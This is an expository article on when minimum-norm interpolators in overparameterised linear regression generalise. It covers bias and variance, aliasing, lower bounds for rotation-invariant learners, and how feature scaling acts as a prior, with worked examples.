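# Minimum-norm interpolation in overparameterised linear models and the assumptions it needs to avoid overfitting

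## What is a minimum-norm interpolator, and why was it expected to overfit?

Linear regression predicts a number, the label, as a weighted sum of measured quantities, the features. The weights are the model's parameters. Least squares, the usual way to choose them, minimises the sum of squared errors on a set of training examples. There is normally one best choice when there are more examples than parameters. A model with more parameters than examples is called overparameterised (or overcomplete), and infinitely many choices of its parameters reproduce every training label exactly, including any random error in the labels. Each of these exact fits is an interpolator, and the minimum-norm interpolator is the one with the shortest parameter vector.

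Statisticians long regarded fitting noisy labels exactly as a mistake, because they expected a model that fits the noise in its training data to carry that noise into its predictions. They usually call this failure overfitting. Since 2019, theorists have worked out when the minimum-norm interpolator overfits and when it doesn't, which depends on assumptions about the data and about the relationship that generates the labels.

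### The model

Write x for the vector of d features of one example and y for its label. The standard model is

y = xᵀθ* + ε,

where θ* is the target, a fixed parameter vector that the analyst does not know, and ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ², independent of x. There are n training examples. Their feature vectors form the rows of an n × d matrix X, and their labels form a vector, also written y.

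A linear model is linear in its parameters but need not be linear in its input. For example, with the features 1, t and t² built from a single input t, the prediction θ₁ + θ₂t + θ₃t² is a curve in t but still a weighted sum of the features. Sinusoids of t would also work as features. *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?*, a survey by Dar, Muthukumar and Baraniuk (2021), uses the same equations for features that are linear in the input and for features that are arbitrary fixed functions of it, possibly infinitely many. The analyst fixes the features in advance, and training sets only the weights, whereas a neural network normally adjusts its features during training.

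### Infinitely many exact fits, and the shortest one

An exact fit solves Xθ = y, which is n equations in d unknowns. When d > n, the null space of X, which contains every vector v with Xv = 0, has at least d − n dimensions. Adding a nonzero v from this space to the parameters leaves every training prediction unchanged, so adding it to one exact fit gives another. An exact fit exists for every possible set of labels if the rows of X are linearly independent, which the rest of this section assumes.

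To find the shortest, look for an exact fit that is a combination of the training feature vectors, θ̂ = Xᵀa, with one coefficient in a for each example. The condition Xθ̂ = y becomes XXᵀa = y. The n × n matrix XXᵀ holds the inner products between examples and is invertible when the rows are independent, so a = (XXᵀ)⁻¹y and

θ̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

Any other exact fit has the form θ̂ + v, where v is nonzero and Xv = 0. Since θ̂ᵀv = aᵀXv = 0, θ̂ and v are orthogonal, and Pythagoras gives ‖θ̂ + v‖² = ‖θ̂‖² + ‖v‖². Every other exact fit therefore has a larger norm. Mattsson, Zachariah and Stoica give an elementary proof along these lines in a 2023 lecture-notes column. They add that the part of the target in the null space of X has no effect on the training data, so it cannot be learned from them, and that the minimum-norm fit sets this part to zero. Setting it to zero is a choice that no observation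 supports.

The smallest case has one example and two parameters. Take x = (2, 1) and y = 5. The exact fits are the points on the line 2θ₁ + θ₂ = 5, such as (2.5, 0) and (0, 5). Since XXᵀ = 5, a = 1 and the minimum-norm fit is θ̂ = (2, 1).

| Exact fit | Squared length | Prediction at x = (1, 0) | Prediction at x = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| (2.5, 0) | 6.25 | 2.5 | 0 |
| (0, 5) | 25 | 0 | 5 |

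The alternatives differ from θ̂ by (0.5, −1) and (−2, 4), both perpendicular to (2, 1). All three fit the training example perfectly, but their predictions differ widely elsewhere. If the true parameters were (0, 5), the shortest fit would be a poor one.

### Two other routes to the same solution

Analysts rarely have to ask for the shortest fit, because the commonest training algorithm ends there anyway. Gradient descent on squared error starts from some θ₀ and repeats the step

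θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + ηXᵀ(y − Xθₖ),

where η is a small positive step size. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, prove in a few lines where this leads when θ₀ = 0. Each step is Xᵀ times some vector, hence a combination of the training feature vectors, and a sum of such steps from zero is one too. The residual rₖ = y − Xθₖ obeys rₖ₊₁ = (I − ηXXᵀ)rₖ. If η is at most one over the largest eigenvalue of XXᵀ, every eigenvalue of I − ηXXᵀ is at least 0 and below 1, so the residual shrinks to zero. The limit is thus an exact fit of the form Xᵀa, and the derivation above shows that there is only one.

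In the example, with η = 0.1, the iterates are (1, 0.5), (1.5, 0.75), (1.75, 0.875) and so on, each step covering half the remaining distance to (2, 1). If gradient descent starts at (0, 5) instead, the residual is already zero, so it stays there. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) note in *Deep learning* that, in general, gradient descent ends at the exact fit closest to where it started.

The second route is ridge regression, which minimises ‖y − Xθ‖² + λ‖θ‖², the least-squares error plus a penalty on squared length, with λ > 0. Its solution is Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹y. As λ falls to zero, this becomes the minimum-norm formula, which is why Hastie and colleagues call the interpolator "ridgeless". For the single example, the ridge solution is (2, 1) multiplied by 5/(5 + λ). Setting λ = 5 gives (1, 0.5), which predicts 2.5 for a label of 5, while λ = 0.1 gives roughly (1.96, 0.98), which predicts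 4.90.

Ridge regression is usually justified on the grounds that it fits less of the noise by not matching the labels exactly. (It also has a Bayesian justification, in which small parameters are more probable in advance.) The first justification no longer applies at λ = 0. Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, therefore suggest distinguishing regularisation, which changes the outputs on the training data, from inductive bias, which is a preference among functions that leaves those outputs unchanged. Minimum-norm interpolation has only an inductive bias, so if it predicts well, the preference for short parameter vectors must somehow suit the problem.

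### Excess risk, bias and variance

The excess risk of θ̂ is its expected squared error on a new example minus that of the best linear predictor, which under this model is θ* itself. The prediction error is y − xᵀθ̂ = ε − xᵀ(θ̂ − θ*). The new example's noise has mean zero and is independent of everything else, so squaring and averaging gives σ² plus the average of (xᵀ(θ̂ − θ*))². The target's own error is σ². What remains is

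excess risk = (θ̂ − θ*)ᵀΣ(θ̂ − θ*),

where Σ = E[xxᵀ] is the covariance matrix of the features, taken to have mean zero. Always predicting zero has excess risk θ*ᵀΣθ*, the null risk. A fit that cannot beat the null risk has learned nothing of use.

Substituting the model into the formula for θ̂ splits the parameter error in two:

θ̂ − θ* = −Πθ* + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε,

where Π is the projection onto the null space of X and ε now collects the noise in all n labels. Averaging the excess risk over that noise, with the training inputs held fixed, removes the cross term and leaves

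- bias: θ*ᵀΠΣΠθ*
- variance: σ² tr[(XXᵀ)⁻¹XΣXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹].

The squared bias comes from the part of the target that the training examples do not capture, and it would remain even if the labels had no noise. The variance comes from fitting the noise and does not depend on the target.

Suppose in the running example that θ* = (1, 2), σ² = 1 and Σ is the identity. The noiseless label is 4, so the observed 5 contains one unit of noise. Fitting the noiseless label gives (1.6, 0.8), which differs from θ* by (0.6, −1.2), for a bias of 0.36 + 1.44 = 1.8. The unit of noise shifts the fit by (0.4, 0.2), for a variance of 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.2. The expected excess risk is therefore 2.0, compared with a null risk of 5. Nine tenths of that excess risk comes from having only one example, and the rest comes from fitting its noise.

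### The covariance spectrum

Features whose covariance Σ is the identity are isotropic, meaning the data vary equally in all directions. Real features are seldom isotropic. The eigenvectors of Σ are perpendicular directions in feature space, and the eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, called the covariance spectrum, give the variance of the data along each. (The subscripts distinguish them from the ridge penalty λ.) The excess risk is the sum of the squared parameter errors along these directions, each weighted by its eigenvalue.

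If two uncorrelated features have λ₁ = 4 and λ₂ = 0.04, their typical sizes are 2 and 0.2. An error of 1 in the first parameter then adds 4 to the excess risk, while the same error in the second adds 0.04.

The spectrum also affects where the noise goes, and *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) centres its analysis on this double role. With a single training example at x = (2, 0.2), one unit of label noise shifts the minimum-norm fit by about (0.495, 0.050). Nearly all of the shift lands on the high-variance feature, and it adds about 0.98 to the excess risk. Fitting the noise with the low-variance feature alone would not reduce this risk. Errors in the second parameter matter less, but that parameter would have to move by 5 to account for one unit of label noise, which would add 0.04 × 25 = 1 to the excess risk.

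### The textbook warning

*Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021) collects examples of the traditional attitude to interpolation. A book on nonparametric statistics dismisses a procedure because it may interpolate the data and "hence is not a reasonable estimate". A popular reference work warns that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly". Bartlett, Long and colleagues quote another textbook, which calls interpolating fits "unlikely to predict future data well at all". Standard practice also avoided interpolation. Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2019) observe in *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* that the usual estimators regularise to remove noise, even when the target has only a few nonzero parameters and recovering it from few examples is feasible.

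The warning had a sound basis in classical learning theory, which bounds the error on new data by the training error plus a term that grows with the capacity of the model class (roughly, how many different labellings it can fit) and shrinks as the sample size n grows. Enlarging the class lowers the training error but raises the capacity term, so the bound follows a U-shaped curve, and the analyst should choose a class near the minimum. A class rich enough to interpolate any data lies far beyond that minimum, where the bound is too loose to guarantee good predictions but does not prove that they are bad.

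For a sharper argument, suppose we draw fresh labels at the same n training inputs and use an interpolator to predict them. Its prediction at xᵢ is the old label, xᵢᵀθ* + εᵢ, which differs from the best prediction by εᵢ. Averaged over the noise, its excess error at the training inputs is therefore σ², for any interpolator and any n. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin use this comparison to show that standard classical bounds, which don't use the distribution of the inputs, can't fall below a constant when the labels are noisy. An interpolator with small excess risk must therefore predict better at new inputs than at its training inputs, which is the reverse of what one would expect.

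### The experiments that put it in doubt

Doubts about the warning go back at least to 1995, when the statistician Leo Breiman asked why heavily parameterised neural networks do not overfit. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) made the question urgent with the experiments in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. Without explicit regularisation, a network with about 1.65 million parameters classified every training image correctly and reached 85.75% accuracy on test images. When they replaced the labels with random ones, the same network again fitted all of them, but its test accuracy fell to 9.78%, about the level of guessing. Since the architecture and training algorithm were the same both times, the network's capacity could not explain why it predicted well in the first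 case.

Zhang and colleagues also fitted linear models using kernel methods. A kernel is a similarity function K(x, x′) that equals the inner product of two long, possibly infinite, feature vectors. Replacing the entries of XXᵀ with kernel values and solving the same n equations gives the minimum-norm interpolator in those features. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, this exact fit had a test error of 1.2%, and adding a ridge penalty did not improve it. On CIFAR10, with features from a random convolutional network, the exact fit had a test error of 17%, which a ridge penalty lowered to 15%.

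However, the same work also notes that exact fits that predict badly are easy to construct, for instance by forcing a model to match random labels on the test images as well as the training data. The norm was also a poor guide to test error across different feature sets. Preprocessing the MNIST images with wavelets raised the norm of the minimum-norm solution from about 220 to 390 but halved the test error.

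MNIST digits are nearly all legible, however, so their labels contain little noise, and the textbook warning is about noisy labels. Belkin, Ma and Mandal supplied much of the missing evidence by testing kernel interpolators on six real and two synthetic datasets. In one synthetic problem, the two classes overlapped, so even the best possible classifier was wrong about 15.9% of the time. The interpolator's accuracy stayed within 5% of that optimum, with or without extra label noise. In another, with cleanly separated classes, corrupting 1% of the labels made the norm of the solution more than ten times larger, but the test error was about 1%. On MNIST with 80% of the labels corrupted, the interpolators still did far better than chance. Belkin, Ma and Mandal also proved that for smooth kernels, the norm of any function that fits noisy labels with a fixed margin must grow almost exponentially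 with the amount of data, which makes most norm-based guarantees useless here.

These noise experiments measured classification error, which is more forgiving than squared error because a prediction only has to fall on the right side of a threshold. They also did not explain why the minimum-norm fit did so well. Other experiments of the period plotted test error against the number of parameters and found double descent, in which test error peaks near d = n and then falls again. According to Dar and colleagues, no one had a good explanation of that curve until 2019, even for linear regression.

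## Why can no method learn from fewer examples than parameters without assumptions?

Even if the labels contain no noise, so that y = Xθ*, n labels cannot determine all d entries of θ* when d > n. This limits every method, not only the minimum-norm fit.

### What the labels determine

The vector θ* is the sum Pθ* + Πθ*, where P projects onto the span of the training feature vectors and Π projects onto the null space of X. The labels determine Pθ* exactly and do not depend on Πθ*.

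The earlier example had one training input, x = (2, 1), and the target θ* = (1, 2), which gives a noiseless label of 4. Pθ* is (1.6, 0.8), and every target of the form (1.6, 0.8) + c(1, −2) gives the same label. At the new input (4, 2), a multiple of the training input, all of these targets give 8. At (1, −2) they give 5c, which could be any number.

The same reasoning applies to any learner. Take a new input x that does not lie in the span of the training inputs, and a null-space vector v with xᵀv ≠ 0. The targets θ* + cv and θ* − cv produce identical training labels, so the learner makes the same prediction at x for both. But the correct answers differ by 2c·xᵀv, so the squared error is at least c²(xᵀv)² for one or both targets. The data do not limit c, so this error can be arbitrarily large unless an assumption made in advance limits c.

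Signal-processing engineers call this problem aliasing, and *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* uses their standard example. Suppose a function is sampled at the 10 points 0, 0.1, …, 0.9, and the features are the complex sinusoids of frequency 0, 1, …, 99. The sinusoid of frequency 0 is the constant 1. The sinusoid of frequency 10 completes exactly one cycle between neighbouring points, so it also equals 1 at all ten, as do those of frequency 20, 30, …, 90. If all ten labels equal 1, the constant and its nine aliases fit them equally well, so the labels don't determine which is the true function.

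The minimum-norm fit gives each of the ten sinusoids a coefficient of 0.1, because equal coefficients have the smallest sum of squares among those that fit the data. If the target is the constant, its coefficient is too small by 0.9 and the other nine are each too large by 0.1. For new inputs spread evenly over the interval, the excess risk is 0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.9, compared with 1 for predicting zero everywhere.

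### Isotropic features: a fraction n/d survives

The loss of nine tenths in that example is no accident of sinusoids. With isotropic features (Σ = I) and no noise, the excess risk of the minimum-norm fit is the squared length of the part of the target it misses, ‖Πθ*‖². Hastie and colleagues find its average by a symmetry argument. If the entries of X are independent standard Gaussians, rotating the feature space leaves the distribution of X unchanged, so the null space is equally likely to point in any direction. The average of Π must then be a multiple of the identity, cI. Its trace is cd, and the trace of a projection equals the dimension of the space it projects onto, here d − n. Hence c = 1 − n/d and

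expected excess risk = (1 − n/d)‖θ*‖².

The null risk is ‖θ*‖², so the fit recovers a fraction n/d of the squared signal on average. With n = 100 and d = 1,000, it loses 90%, and with the same 100 examples and a million features, it loses 99.99%. The fraction recovered varies little between training sets, with a standard deviation of about 0.013 in the first case. The result also holds without Gaussian features. Hastie and colleagues prove the same limit, as n and d grow in proportion, for independent feature entries with mean zero, unit variance and a finite moment of order slightly above four.

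On average, the fit shrinks each true parameter to n/d of its value. With n = 100 and d = 1,000, the fit keeps about 10% of the squared length of θ*, but its component along θ* accounts for only about 1%. The other 9% is perpendicular to θ* and adds error.

Ridge regression cannot recover the missing part of the parameter vector either. Its solution is also a combination of the training feature vectors, so it has no component in the null space, and Mattsson and colleagues point out that no choice of penalty brings its error below the size of the missing part. Only new examples shrink that part. Each example whose feature vector is linearly independent of the earlier ones removes one dimension from the null space, until none remains at n = d.

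### When the preference for short vectors is correct

The minimum-norm rule can learn almost nothing even when no other way of choosing among the exact fits would do better.

Suppose the entries of θ* are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance τ², so that short parameter vectors have higher probability density than long ones. Then Pθ* and Πθ* are independent. The labels determine Pθ* but carry no information about Πθ*, whose mean given the data is still zero. The posterior mean of θ* is therefore Pθ*, which is the minimum-norm fit. Since a posterior mean minimises expected squared error, no method has a lower excess risk on average over such targets. This average is τ²(d − n), which is a fraction 1 − n/d of the null risk τ²d, as before.

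The target's distribution need not be Gaussian. Warmuth, Kotłowski and Amid (2020), in *A case where a spindly two-layer linear network whips any neural network*, prove the equivalent result for a target that is equally likely to be any vector of length 1. They compare Pθ* + Πθ* with its mirror image Pθ* − Πθ*, which is equally probable and gives the same training labels. Moving the prediction towards one raises the loss on the other by at least as much as it lowers the loss on the first, so the learner does best by predicting with Pθ* alone.

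These problems are hopeless because the prior spreads uncertainty evenly over d directions, and each noiseless label determines the parameters along only one. An analyst who correctly believes that the parameters are small and uses that belief optimally can therefore still do hardly better than always predicting zero.

### A simulation with 500 relevant features

*Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* illustrates this with a simulation in which most features are irrelevant. The features are independent standard Gaussians, and only the first 500 have nonzero parameters. There are 5,000 training examples, ten for each relevant feature, and the noise variance is 0.01 in the basic version. As the total number of features grows, the test error of the minimum-norm interpolator approaches the null risk.

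A plot of the fitted parameters at d = 30,000 shows that the 500 true parameters have shrunk and small false ones have appeared throughout the other 29,500. The paper calls this effect signal "bleed". By the formula above, the survival factor is 5,000/30,000, or one sixth, and the loss from bleeding alone is five sixths of the null risk.

There was enough data for a learner with the right assumptions. A learner who knew in advance which 500 features mattered could have discarded the rest and, without noise, found the target exactly from 500 examples. In the same simulation, methods that search for a few relevant features without being told which ones also did far better than the minimum-norm fit. But nothing distinguishes the first 500 isotropic features from the rest, so the minimum-norm rule has no way to prefer them.

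### Learners that treat every direction alike

The Bayesian result concerns an average over targets, so a method could still do well on simple targets and badly on complicated ones. A series of papers by Manfred Warmuth and co-authors rules this out for a large class of learners.

Some of them use an artificial problem that Jyrki Kivinen and Warmuth had discussed in 1997, and for which Warmuth and Vishwanathan (2005), in *Leaving the Span*, prove lower bounds on the error. The inputs are the rows of a Hadamard matrix, a square matrix with entries of +1 and −1 whose rows are all orthogonal, and the label is simply one of the features. Let d = 4 and let the label be the second feature. Training on the second and third rows gives the minimum-norm fit (0, 0.5, −0.5, 0), with these predictions:

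| Input row | Role | Label | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | unseen | 1 | 0 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | training | −1 | −1 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | training | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −1, −1, 1) | unseen | −1 | 0 |

The squared error averaged over the four rows is one half. But someone who knew that the label copied one feature could have identified that feature from the two training rows, because only the second feature takes the values −1 and 1 there.

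This failure affects every weight vector that is a linear combination of the n training rows. Such a vector is orthogonal to every unseen row, so it predicts zero there, and its average error is at least 1 − n/d. With d = 1,024, ten well-chosen examples are enough to identify the right feature by elimination, but the minimum-norm fit to those ten still has an average error of 0.99.

This orthogonality argument covers learners whose parameters are a combination of the training inputs. The 2020 paper extends it to all rotation-invariant learners, meaning those whose prediction stays the same when one rotates the training inputs and the test input together. Minimum-norm interpolation and ridge regression are rotation-invariant, and so is a neural network trained by gradient descent if its first layer connects every unit to every input and starts from a rotationally symmetric random state. (Rotating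 the inputs rotates that layer's weights in step, and the sums that feed the rest of the network do not change.)

For isotropic Gaussian features and noiseless labels, the proof goes as follows.

1. Rotate the inputs and the target together. The labels stay the same, and so does the distribution of the inputs.
2. A rotation-invariant learner therefore has the same expected error on the rotated target as on the original.
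3. Some rotation carries any vector of length 1 to any other, so the learner's expected error is the same for all targets of length 1.
4. That common value equals the average over all such targets, and by the mirror-image argument no learner can bring the average below 1 − n/d on a new example.
5. The bound therefore holds for each individual target, including one with a single nonzero parameter.

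(The theorem itself gives (1 − n/d)² because it averages over d examples, n of which the learner has already seen.) The minimum-norm fit attains the bound, so no other method, including deep networks, does better on this class. But a target that copies one feature can be learned from a single example, because the label equals one entry of the input and, with Gaussian features, no two entries are equal.

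These bounds vanish at n = d, when noiseless least squares recovers any target. With noise they do not, as Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues (2024), in *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets*, show. They take m examples per parameter, so n = md, and labels equal to one feature plus noise of variance σ². Every rotation-invariant learner then has an expected excess risk of at least

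((d − 1)/d) · σ²/(σ² + m).

For d = 1,024, σ² = 1 and m = 120, this is about 0.0083. According to another theorem in the same paper, a simple learner that is not rotation-invariant stays below about 0.0012 with probability 99.9%. In *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms*, Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2026) find a similar gap in logistic regression, where the model gives the probability of each of two classes and the only noise comes from drawing the class at random. When s parameters are nonzero and there are more examples than parameters, rotation-invariant learners have an excess risk of at least order (d − 1)/n, compared with order s log d/n for a method suited to sparse targets.

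### Which assumptions escape

One way to learn from fewer examples than parameters is to assume that the target is sparse, meaning that few of its parameters are nonzero, and to use a method that exploits this. The minimum-norm fit does not exploit sparsity, since by step 3 it does no better when one feature is relevant than when a thousand are. To exploit sparsity, a method has to treat the given coordinate axes differently from other directions, which a rotation-invariant learner cannot do.

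The best-known way to build in the assumption that few parameters matter is to penalise the sum of their absolute values. Warmuth and his colleagues favour another, the "spindly" network in the title of their 2020 paper, which replaces each weight with a product of two weights, uᵢvᵢ, and trains both by gradient descent from small values. How much each product changes in a step then depends on its current size, so a weight that proves useful early grows quickly while the rest hardly move.

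The 2024 paper tested this on Fashion MNIST, a set of small images of clothing. An ordinary fully connected network and a version with a spindly input layer both reached 85% accuracy. Adding as many random pixels as there were real ones reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 71%, while the spindly network's stayed at 85%. The theorem does not strictly apply to real images, because they are not rotationally symmetric, but the handicap it describes still appeared. This was a single experiment with one small architecture.

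The other way to learn from fewer examples than parameters is to favour some directions over others before seeing any labels, for instance by scaling the features. This can help even a rotation-invariant method, because the lower bounds assume that the inputs have no preferred direction. In an extreme counterexample from their 2024 paper, Warmuth and colleagues double the scale of the relevant feature, so that the data vary most along it. A learner that predicts with the direction of greatest variance is rotation-invariant, and it then finds the target without using any labels.

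Favouring some directions means learning less in others. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (2021) expresses this as a conservation law for kernel regression. The learnability of a target function is the fraction of it that appears in the fit, averaged over training sets. Summed over any complete set of orthogonal functions, learnability is at most n, and it equals n when there is no ridge penalty. Without noise, the map from target to fit is then a projection of rank n, and total learnability is its trace, which equals its rank. With n = 100 and 1,000 isotropic features, every feature has a learnability of 0.1. Anisotropic features could bring it close to 1 in nearly 100 directions, but then it would be close to 0 in almost all the others.

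Changing the kernel does not remove this limit either. Warmuth and Vishwanathan let the learner replace the Hadamard rows with any feature vectors, and they consider all d possible targets at once. The predictions for every target on every row form a d × d matrix of rank at most n, while the matrix of correct labels has d singular values, all equal to √d. Even the closest matrix of rank n misses d − n of them, so the total squared error is at least d(d − n), or an average of 1 − n/d per prediction. *The limits of squared Euclidean distance regularization* (Dereziński and Warmuth, 2014) extends this kind of bound beyond squared error, again for any kernel.

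A learner can still do better than average on individual targets. If it keeps only the first n columns of the Hadamard matrix as features, a suitable choice of n training rows lets it predict n of the targets perfectly, while it predicts zero everywhere for the other d − n. The choice of features determines which targets it can predict, regardless of the training examples.

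## What does a preference for small parameters assume about the target?

When we choose the features for a minimum-norm fit, we make an assumption about the target. Bayesian regression makes this assumption explicit by treating the norm as a probability distribution over targets.

### The shortest fit as a Bayesian estimate

For noiseless labels, the minimum-norm fit was the posterior mean when the entries of θ* were independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance τ². The same parameter-norm prior also covers noisy labels. It gives a parameter vector θ a probability density proportional to exp(−‖θ‖²/2τ²), which depends only on its length. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², the density of the labels given θ is proportional to exp(−‖y − Xθ‖²/2σ²). Bayes' rule multiplies the two densities. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −2σ² shows that the most probable θ minimises

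‖y − Xθ‖² + (σ²/τ²)‖θ‖².

This is ridge regression with penalty λ = σ²/τ². The posterior distribution is Gaussian, so its most probable value is also its mean. As σ² falls to zero, the estimate approaches the minimum-norm interpolator.

A prior that favours small parameters doesn't justify fitting noise, so someone who holds this prior but expects noisy labels should use ridge regression, which does not fit the labels exactly.

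Nor does the interpolator depend on how small the parameters are. If the prior covariance of θ* is any invertible matrix C, the posterior mean is

θ̂ = CXᵀ(XCXᵀ + σ²I)⁻¹y,

which is equivalent to the formula that Polson and Sokolov (2025), in *Bayesian Double Descent*, use for polynomial regression. Without noise it becomes CXᵀ(XCXᵀ)⁻¹y, and multiplying C by a constant changes nothing. What the interpolator assumes is how large the parameters are relative to one another, and how they are correlated.

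### Changing a unit changes the prior

If feature k is multiplied by a positive weight w_k and its new parameter is β_k, then its parameter in the original units is α_k = w_kβ_k. The minimum-norm solution for β minimises the sum of β_k², which equals the sum of α_k²/w_k². If each β_k has prior variance τ², then α_k has prior variance w_k²τ², so multiplying a feature by w_k has the same effect as giving its original parameter a prior variance proportional to w_k².

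In the earlier example with x = (2, 1) and y = 5, the minimum-norm fit was (2, 1). If the second feature is instead recorded in units that make its values four times as large, the training input becomes (2, 4) and the minimum-norm fit becomes (0.5, 1), or (0.5, 4) in the original units. The prediction at the original input (0, 1) rises from 1 to 4, although only the unit of measurement has changed. Ordinary least squares with more examples than parameters doesn't have this problem when its solution is unique, because its coefficients adjust to cancel any change of units.

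Routine preprocessing therefore involves a prior. If an analyst leaves uncorrelated features in their raw units, the prior variance of each feature's contribution to the label is proportional to the feature's variance. This favours targets that depend mainly on the directions in which the data vary most. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation instead assumes that all features contribute equally. An analyst can also whiten correlated features, mixing and rescaling them until their covariance is the identity. This assumes that every direction matters equally, and the fit then recovers only about n/d of the squared signal.

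Mixing and rescaling the features can produce any Gaussian prior with an invertible covariance. But no Gaussian prior can represent the belief that only a few, unknown features matter, because its relative variances must be fixed before any labels are observed.

### Sinusoids that agree on the training points

*Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* calculates the exact effect of the weights for the sinusoids in the aliasing example. The general case has n evenly spaced training inputs and d frequencies, 0, 1, …, d − 1, where d is a multiple of n. Each frequency k below n has d/n − 1 aliases, at k + n, k + 2n and so on. Sinusoids from different alias groups are orthogonal on the training points, so the minimum-norm fit can be computed separately for each group.

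Let the target again be the constant 1, at frequency 0. The fit matches the labels if the coefficients in its group sum to 1. With feature weights w_k, the fit minimises the sum of α_k²/w_k² over the group subject to that constraint. Setting the derivatives to zero makes each coefficient proportional to w_k², so the coefficient left on the constant is

w₀² / (w₀² + wₙ² + w₂ₙ² + …).

The paper calls this fraction the survival factor. It is the constant's share of the group's total prior variance. With equal weights it is n/d.

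For n = 10 and d = 1,000, equal weights give the constant a coefficient of 0.01. With w_k = 1/(1 + k), the squared weights in its group are 1, 1/121, 1/441 and so on, which sum to about 1.014, so the coefficient is about 0.986. With a million features, the coefficient falls to 0.00001 under equal weights but stays at about 0.986 under the decreasing weights, because the squared weights of the aliases have a finite sum.

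The same weights determine how the fit spreads the noise. Label noise of variance σ² is spread evenly over the n alias groups, so each receives a variance of σ²/n, which the fit divides within the group as it divides a signal. The excess risk from noise is therefore σ²/n times the sum of the squared shares over all groups. With equal weights, each group contains 100 shares of 0.01, whose squares sum to 0.01, so the excess risk is 0.01σ². With w_k = 1/(1 + k), it is about 0.66σ².

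The table adds a third choice, which gives the constant a squared weight of 9,900 and every other frequency a weight of 1. The three middle columns give the excess risk for noiseless targets, each a single sinusoid with a null risk of 1.

| Feature weights | Target: frequency 0 | Target: frequency 9 | Target: frequency 10 | Added by noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01σ² |
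| 1/(1 + k) | 0.0003 | 0.18 | 1.96 | 0.66σ² |
| Only frequency 0 favoured | 0.0001 | 0.99 | 1.98 | 0.11σ² |

(These figures square the coefficients themselves. The paper's printed formula for the "contamination" from aliases has second powers of the weights where its own coefficients require fourth powers.)

Decreasing weights preserve low-frequency signals, but they also preserve noise in the same alias groups, because it is indistinguishable from signal. The survival factor under these weights is still 0.61 at frequency 9, so much of the noise stays at low frequencies instead of spreading thinly over the aliases. Weights that favour only the constant preserve noise in just one group out of ten, but the model then learns almost nothing about the other frequencies.

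The column for frequency 10 shows how a wrong prior can increase the error. This target is an alias of the constant, so it gives the same training labels. With either unequal choice of weights, the fit puts nearly all of the signal on the constant, and its excess risk is almost twice that of predicting zero. Equal weights also fail on this target, but they do slightly better than predicting zero.

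According to the paper, the interpolator can approach zero excess risk on noisy data as n and d grow only if the survival factor approaches 1 at the frequencies that make up the target and 0 at nearly all the others. The effective ranks of later theory express similar requirements for general features. A simulation with 500 training points and 11,000 sinusoids illustrates the requirement on the target's frequencies, using a sign function, which jumps from −1 to 1, as the target. A strong preference for low frequencies approximates it well, and weakening the preference lets the signal bleed into the aliases.

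### A prior hidden in the data

Feature weights can be implicit. *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* gives another example, in which the minimum-norm fit succeeds even though the analyst applies no weights. Each of the ten training labels equals 1 plus noise of variance 0.01. The d features are independent Gaussians with mean 1 and variance 0.01, and they carry no information about the noise. The test error falls as d grows well beyond ten.

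In the isotropic simulation with 500 relevant features, by contrast, the error approached the null risk. The result differs in the present example because every feature is roughly 1, so the average of the features closely approximates the constant, with a variance of only 0.01/d. A parameter vector with every entry equal to 1/d predicts this average, and its squared length is only 1/d. The constant can therefore be represented by a short parameter vector, which gets shorter as features are added.

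Under the prior, the direction in which all parameters are equal contributes a variance of about dτ² to the prediction, and each perpendicular direction contributes 0.01τ². With 1,000 features, the prior therefore favours the constant over any one competitor by a factor of about 100,000. This preference comes from the matrix of average products E[xxᵀ], which has one eigenvalue of about d and d − 1 eigenvalues of 0.01.

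The limit for large d is easy to compute. The inner product of two different training inputs is close to d, and that of an input with itself is close to 1.01d. Substituting these values into the minimum-norm formula gives a prediction of

n/(n + 0.01) times the average label,

or about 0.999 times the average when n = 10. The excess risk is then about σ²/n = 0.001, the same as for an analyst who knew that the target was constant and averaged the labels. The fit still reproduces each noisy label exactly, but it does so through small differences between the inputs, whose effect on new predictions vanishes as d grows.

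Subtracting 1 from every feature would remove this prior. The centred features are isotropic and have no direction that resembles a constant, so for large d the fit would predict almost zero on new inputs, with an excess risk close to 1. Adding an intercept, a constant term that the norm does not penalise, would restore the preference for a constant. Statistical software often centres features and adds an intercept by default. Doing both assumes that the average label needs no shrinking.

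### The same polynomials in different coordinates

Two sets of features can span the same functions and still give different minimum-norm fits. For example, every quadratic is a combination of the monomials 1, t and t², and also of the first three Legendre polynomials, which are orthogonal over [−1, 1]. These polynomials are 1, √3 t and √5(3t² − 1)/2 when each is scaled to have an average square of 1 over that interval.

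Suppose there is one training example, with t = 1 and y = 1. The monomials 1, t and t² all equal 1 there, so the minimum-norm fit gives each a coefficient of one third. The Legendre features equal 1, √3 and √5, whose squares sum to 9, so their minimum-norm fit is [1 + 3t + 5(3t² − 1)/2]/9. Both fits are quadratics that pass through the training point, but at t = 0 the monomial fit predicts 0.33 and the Legendre fit predicts −0.17.

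Independent priors with equal variances on the Legendre coefficients imply correlated priors with unequal variances on the monomial coefficients. If each Legendre coefficient has variance 1, the coefficients of 1, t and t² have variances of 2.25, 3 and 11.25, and the coefficients of 1 and t² have a covariance of −3.75.

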